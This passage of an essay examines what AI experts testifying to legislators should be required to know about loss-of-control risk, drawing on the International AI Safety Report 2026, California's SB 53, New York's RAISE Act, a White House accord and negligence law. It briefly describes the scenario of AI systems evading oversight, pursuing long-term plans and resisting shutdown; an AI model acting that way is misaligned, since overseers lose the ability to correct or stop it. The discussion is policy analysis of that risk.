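Requiring an expert to know something can be worthwhile even if it doesn't change his opinion. If the professor had read everything and still thought the bill unnecessary, his testimony would be more useful, because he would have to give his reason and the committee could ask other witnesses about it. He would probably also drop the word "always", since experts on AI are seldom that sure when asked for probabilities. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in experts'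 forecasts came from disagreement between them and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. A committee that hears two confident witnesses doesn't learn about that uncertainty.

An adviser who fails in this duty may still reach some justified conclusions. Benton describes a teacher who slightly miscounts her class and infers that she has enough handouts. She printed plenty, so she knows there are enough, even though she should have counted correctly. Benton uses such cases against Goldberg, whose account seems to imply that the mistake makes the teacher's conclusion less justified. The safety researcher may be in a similar position. If she concludes only that companies should test their off switches, that conclusion is safe even if she is wrong about training in several ways. Her prediction that next year's systems will resist and the professor's "always" have no such margin for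 error.

### Standards from outside

If neither community asks enough of its advisers, a higher standard might come from outside. The best candidate is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain commissioned the series. Bengio and colleagues say that more than 100 experts contributed, that 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to an advisory panel, and that the experts had full discretion over the content. The contributors include both Stuart Russell, who has warned about alignment, and Thomas Dietterich, who declined to take AI Impacts' survey.

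Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* summarises the report's view that people could lose control of AI systems if the systems learned to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist shutdown. Current systems may show early signs of these abilities, but experts disagree widely about how likely such scenarios are. Anyone who had read even this summary would have known not to say "always" or "will".

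However, the report doesn't require anyone to read it. It could still come to set a standard if people began to reproach advisers who had not read it, and a committee could start this by asking every witness to respond to its account of loss of control. Other official documents may be used in the same way. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites a preliminary report that a UN scientific panel issued in July. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists ways of assessing loss-of-control risk as research priorities, but that list doesn't set out what researchers should already know.

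Recent laws impose duties on companies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties. Neither law specifies what an individual expert must know. They may have an indirect effect, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes some incidents in which a system evades its developer's control. An employee who writes a company's safety plan almost certainly has to learn how that might happen. The professor and the safety researcher don't work for such companies, so the laws don't affect them even indirectly.

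The White House accord of September 2026 is less demanding. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its message to the companies as "police yourselves". *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines in December, but that the accord remains nonbinding. The companies are to hire outside auditors by the end of that month, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that standards for the companies' controls are due in January. Those standards could eventually shape what auditors have to know. But the companies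 have an interest in undemanding standards, and if they write them themselves, they could capture the auditing profession before it is properly established.

Negligence law comes closer to a duty to know. Suppose an AI company can't shut down a system in time to prevent an injury, and argues that no other company had a better off switch. If the company counted as an ordinary business, an American court could still find the whole industry's precautions inadequate, as in the case of the tugs without radios. If AI developers counted as professionals, their own customs might protect them more, as medical custom long protected doctors. Legal scholars have debated whether software developers should count as professionals, but courts have generally refused to treat them that way. If a court treated an AI system as a product, it might also hold the developer to the knowledge of an expert, as one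 court did with asbestos manufacturers.

In such a case, an injured person's lawyers could use the published safety plans to show that a rival company was more careful. If the plans showed that every company had adopted the same weak precaution, the court would have to decide for itself whether that precaution was enough.

Even so, the defendant would be the company. The professor could be called to testify about what the industry knew, but nobody is likely to sue him for telling a committee, in good faith but wrongly, that an off switch always works.
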